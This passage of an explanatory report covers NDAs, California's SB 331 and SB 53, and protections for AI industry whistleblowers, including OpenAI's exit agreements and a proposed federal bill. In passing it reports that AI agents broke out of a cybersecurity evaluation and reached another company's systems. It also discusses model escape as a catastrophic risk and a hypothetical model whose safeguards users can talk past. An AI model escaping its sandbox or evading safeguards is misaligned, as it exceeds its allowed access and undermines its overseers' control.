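| Pinterest, Expensify, Twilio | Add California's carve-out to all employment agreements | Any unlawful conduct |
| Salesforce | Stop using NDAs to prevent workers from speaking | Harassment and discrimination |
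| Alphabet, Google's parent | State that its agreements do not prohibit disclosure of the facts | Harassment and discrimination |
| Microsoft | Leave non-disclosure clauses out of separation agreements | No separate list of subjects reported |
| Apple | Not enforce existing restrictions | Harassment, discrimination and conduct that workers believe is unlawful |

The first group's promise covers the widest range of subjects because it gives workers everywhere the wording that California requires. In a document for its shareholders, Alphabet phrased its statement as a description of its existing agreements, so it's hard to tell how much changed.

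It is also hard to say how far the coalition caused these changes. Salesforce talked to the group before making its commitment, while Google refused to, as Hinchliffe reports. Alphabet had already agreed to limit such clauses in a $300 million settlement with shareholders, according to Open MIC's *Apple Shareholders Reject Company Recommendation and Vote for Transparency on Concealment Clauses*. Pinterest also settled a lawsuit with its shareholders, and under the November 2021 agreement it released former employees from NDAs that stopped them talking about race or sex discrimination, as The Verge's *Pinterest Settles Lawsuit That Alleged Racial and Gender Discrimination* (2021) reported. A carve-out in future contracts would not have helped those former employees.

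Apple is the strongest case for the campaign's influence, because the company resisted a proposal for a report, lost the vote and then produced the report. Benton's part is documented, as Nia's document lists her as the contact for questions about the proposal. Ozoma's part is less direct. She was Benton's partner in the coalition, and both the California law and the Pinterest dispute were central to Nia's argument.

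### Evidence of effects

There appears to be no study of whether SB 331 itself has led workers to speak more freely. The closest evidence comes from the economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr, who studied earlier state laws that limited NDAs, including California's from 2018. They compared Glassdoor reviews of employers in states with and without the new limits. Workers became more willing to post negative reviews after the laws passed, which suggests that NDAs had been holding back criticism.

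Those laws took effect before SB 331, so the results do not show what SB 331 added in California. Glassdoor reviews are also anonymous, so a worker who will write one may still be unwilling to do as Ozoma did and speak to a journalist under her own name.

The employers' main prediction is also untested. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of severance offers in California before and after 2022, and a simple count would not be enough to test the prediction, because technology companies laid off large numbers of people in those years for other reasons. As of April 2026, the legislature had not amended section 12964.5 of the California Government Code since SB 331.

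## What does this work mean for whistleblowers in the AI industry?

In May 2024, more than two years after the Silenced No More Act took effect, the press exposed the separation agreements used by OpenAI, a San Francisco company. The agreements barred departing employees from ever criticising the company, even on the basis of public information, and from revealing that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Whistleblower Network News noted that non-disparagement clauses were widespread in the technology industry but that putting vested equity at risk was unusual.

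Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned that spring, refused to sign. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he was giving up was about 85 percent of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. Vox published an investigation of the agreements on 17 May. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the provision, but Vox later reported that he and other executives had signed off on it.

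OpenAI also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements. It released former employees from their existing clauses, except where the company had also agreed not to disparage them. By one estimate, more than 500 people may have signed these clauses, though only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them.

Bad publicity achieved all this without a court or regulator, much as shareholder pressure had at Apple. The result has a similar weakness. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that OpenAI's promises did not change the law that had allowed it to propose the terms, so another AI company could propose similar ones.

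In California, SB 331 may already have limited such terms, since it covers separation agreements. Nobody seems to have published a legal analysis of whether it applied to OpenAI's agreements. Bullock and Arnold think that state law might have prevented OpenAI from enforcing the terms against a genuine whistleblower, but they do not mention SB 331. A Californian employee had a good argument that the non-disparagement clause was unenforceable if the agreement lacked the carve-out for unlawful acts. Even with the carve-out, the clause could still stop the employee from criticising anything lawful, which probably included most of what worried Kokotajlo.

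### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned the signatories were "not yet regulated". It asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, create anonymous reporting processes, support open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who shared confidential information about risks.

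Ozoma's case at Pinterest involved race and sex discrimination, which was already illegal. SB 331 was written for cases like hers, so it does not cover workers who speak out about unregulated risks.

Some companies have since made promises of their own. In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, scored companies on making clear that their NDAs and non-disparagement clauses do not block safety disclosures. AIWI reports that Anthropic received 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta and xAI 0. These scores measure published commitments, so they do not show how a company would treat an employee who relied on one.

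### A lawful but dangerous release

Suppose Lena tests models at a large AI company in San Francisco. A routine evaluation shows that users can talk a new model into planning and carrying out cyberattacks that could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that Lena thinks are easy to get around, and releases the model on schedule. The example comes from Bullock and Arnold, who consider it highly uncertain whether such a release would be illegal. Assume that it is legal and that Lena knows this.

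| Law | What it protects | Does it protect Lena's warning? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 331 | Telling anyone about unlawful conduct at work, whatever a separation agreement says | No |
| California's general whistleblower law | Reporting a legal violation to the government or to someone at the company with authority to act | No |
| SEC rule against obstructing reports | Telling the SEC about a possible securities violation | Only if the company may have misled investors |
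| SB 53 | Reporting a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to certain recipients | Probably not |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Reporting a substantial and specific danger to officials or inside the company | Probably, if Congress passes it |

The SEC rule also covers privately held companies, and the SEC has fined one for breaking it. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers invoked the rule in a complaint to the SEC, alleging that the company's NDAs illegally prohibited employees from warning regulators about serious AI risks. Five senators wrote to Altman that month, and Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, followed in August. The SEC has not disclosed whether it took any action. The route is awkward because employees worried about AI safety had to take their case to a financial regulator.

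Lena's position is stronger if the company publicly misrepresents the test results, as it does in Bullock and Arnold's version. SB 53 now forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the company promised in its framework to fix such weaknesses before a release, the release broke the law, and any employee could report it under the general whistleblower law. Lena should therefore read the framework before deciding she has nothing to report. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, describes this wider range of reportable violations as the Act's major success for whistleblowers.

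### Who and what SB 53 covers

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's three sponsors, and Earthseed is not among them.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Newer models have probably lengthened that list.

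Any employee of these companies can report a violation of the Act, but only a "covered employee" is protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. The definition includes only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include losing control of a model, if this kills or injures someone, and the theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), if this causes injury or property damage. LawAI thinks the definition could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and that the courts may have to decide. Lena tests models for dangerous abilities, so she is probably covered, but a colleague in sales who saw her results would not be.

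Contractors have no protection under the Act. An earlier version covered them, and the committee lists their removal among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. AI companies often hire contractors to evaluate models and attack them in search of weaknesses, so some of the people most likely to find a danger cannot safely report it.

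The danger must also be very large. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

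- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

Lena's warning probably fails two requirements. Damage of tens of millions of dollars is far below the threshold, and a cyberattack that a person directs does not count, however much damage it does. LawAI notes that New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a risk of significant harm to even one person.

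In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) conclude in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that it is unclear whether an employee who had foreseen this and told the government would have been protected. An escape from the developer's control is a kind of risk SB 53 covers, but the employee would also have needed grounds to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and few people could show that in advance.

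### Reporting under SB 53

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include the press or the public. SB 331 lets a worker tell anyone about illegal conduct, while SB 53 protects some warnings about lawful dangers, but only when they are made to the listed recipients. The 2024 letter asked for protection for employees who warn the public about lawful dangers, and neither law provides it.

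Bullock and Arnold defend a similar restriction in the federal bill, because a broader right could let disgruntled employees pass trade secrets to competitors. The restriction could also improve safety in a case like Lena's, where a detailed public account of how to get past the safeguards could help attackers. It is harder to defend when the official recipients can do nothing. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

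A large frontier developer must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. It must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. Good faith is enough to use the process, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. LawAI points out that an honest employee with weak evidence could use the process properly, lose their anonymity and then have no claim under SB 53 if the company fired them.

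The Act forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures, so in this narrow area it does for AI safety what SB 331 did for harassment and discrimination. If an employee who sues over retaliation shows that a report probably contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. The employee can also recover legal fees and ask for an early injunction. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, so the lawsuit is the only serious deterrent for a company with revenue above $500 million.

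As of December 2026, there are no public figures on how often employees have used these rules. The Attorney General's annual reports, with anonymised information about employees' disclosures, begin in January 2027. The disclosures themselves are exempt from California's public records law.

### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Two other Republicans and three Democrats joined him (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign country steal a company's models. Employees could report to the appropriate federal officials or through internal channels, but the bill would not protect disclosures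 to the media.

Lena's report to a federal agency would probably qualify for protection. If the company fired her for it, she could seek reinstatement and double back pay in federal court, even if she had signed an arbitration clause. No contract could waive these rights, so an agreement like OpenAI's could not lawfully prevent her from reporting.

A similar standard has protected federal employees for decades, which makes it easier to predict how courts would read this one. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out evaluators who test models under contract, and employees who report violations of state AI laws. Someone who told a federal agency about a breach of SB 53 might therefore have to rely on California law for protection.

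The bill has stalled. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, shows no action since the day Grassley introduced the bill, when it was referred to a Senate committee. That same June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). It is unclear whether the amendment will survive.

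Congress has meanwhile turned to larger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills under discussion in early December, each of which would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. Such a regulator could give Lena an official recipient with the power to act on her report, which SB 53 does not. Whistleblower protection seems to have become a lower priority, even for people who cite whistleblowers. A September 2026 letter to Senate leaders from a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group, cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to legislate, but left whistleblower protections out of its minimum demands and listed them among other measures that deserved attention (ARI, 2026).

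### The Handbook's contributors and the AI laws

Several people who helped with the Tech Worker Handbook have links to this debate. The Handbook's *Acknowledgments* page lists Stephen Kohn, chairman of the National Whistleblower Center, and Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project. Both organisations have endorsed the federal bill. Kohn reportedly also spoke for the OpenAI whistleblowers who complained to the SEC. Mary Inman, another of the Handbook's legal advisers, reportedly now works with Psst, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers.

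These connections are weak evidence that the Handbook led to the AI proposals. Kohn had been winning whistleblower cases since 1984, and Devine joined the Government Accountability Project in 1979. Both would probably have become interested in AI whistleblowers even if Ozoma had never published anything. The field is small, so a project consulting its leading American lawyers in 2021 was likely to include some who would later work on AI whistleblowing.

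Older laws and rules also help explain the legal similarities. SB 53's whistleblower rules extend California's general whistleblower law, and the SEC rule restricting silencing contracts predates SB 331. Sayidali and colleagues compare the AI proposals with the financial whistleblower laws that followed the Enron scandal and the 2008 crisis.

AIWI credits the OpenAI affair and the 2024 letter with influencing both California's SB 53 and the federal bill. The claim about SB 53 needs some caution, because SB 1047, the broader AI bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, already contained whistleblower provisions. The Assembly committee traces SB 53 to the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto. Neither account mentions Earthseed or the Silenced No More Act.

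### Ozoma on speaking out in 2026

In her January 2026 conversation with De Angelis, Ozoma said it had become much harder for technology workers to speak up. She had "no doubt" that many of the workers cut in the industry's mass layoffs had spoken out at some point, and that companies had simply included them in the layoffs. She offered no figures, and her claim is hard to test because a company that cuts thousands of jobs rarely has to explain why it chose any one person. SB 53's rule on the burden of proof would help a worker in such a case, but only if the law protects the report they made.

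That same month, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Concerns about child safety would usually fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so to be protected, an employee in California who raised them would generally need reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken a law.

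Ozoma was equally pessimistic about federal enforcement. She said the agencies that handle labour issues had lost many of their lawyers under the Trump administration, and that a worker who filed a federal complaint was now "just as likely" to see a ruling for the employer. If she is right, being able to go to court under the federal bill matters more than the agency help it offers. She also said advocates should be careful not to ask people to martyr themselves. She did not discuss SB 53 or the federal bill, although she now works on technology policy at Kapor Center Advocacy.

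Ozoma's main concern about AI in the conversation was the people who label data for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. She and De Angelis discussed how AI companies hire these workers through many separate agencies in countries such as Kenya and Bangladesh, so the engineers who depend on the labels often cannot contact the people who make them. Some labellers look at horrific material for very low pay. Ozoma argued that if companies can silence their best-paid American staff, who have money and access to lawyers, labellers have far less chance of being heard.

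SB 53 does not cover a data labeller in Nairobi, because it excludes contractors and because California's labour code applies only to employment contracts under Californian law. The amendment to the defence bill would cover contractors, but it may not help someone who works abroad for an agency that the AI company hired.
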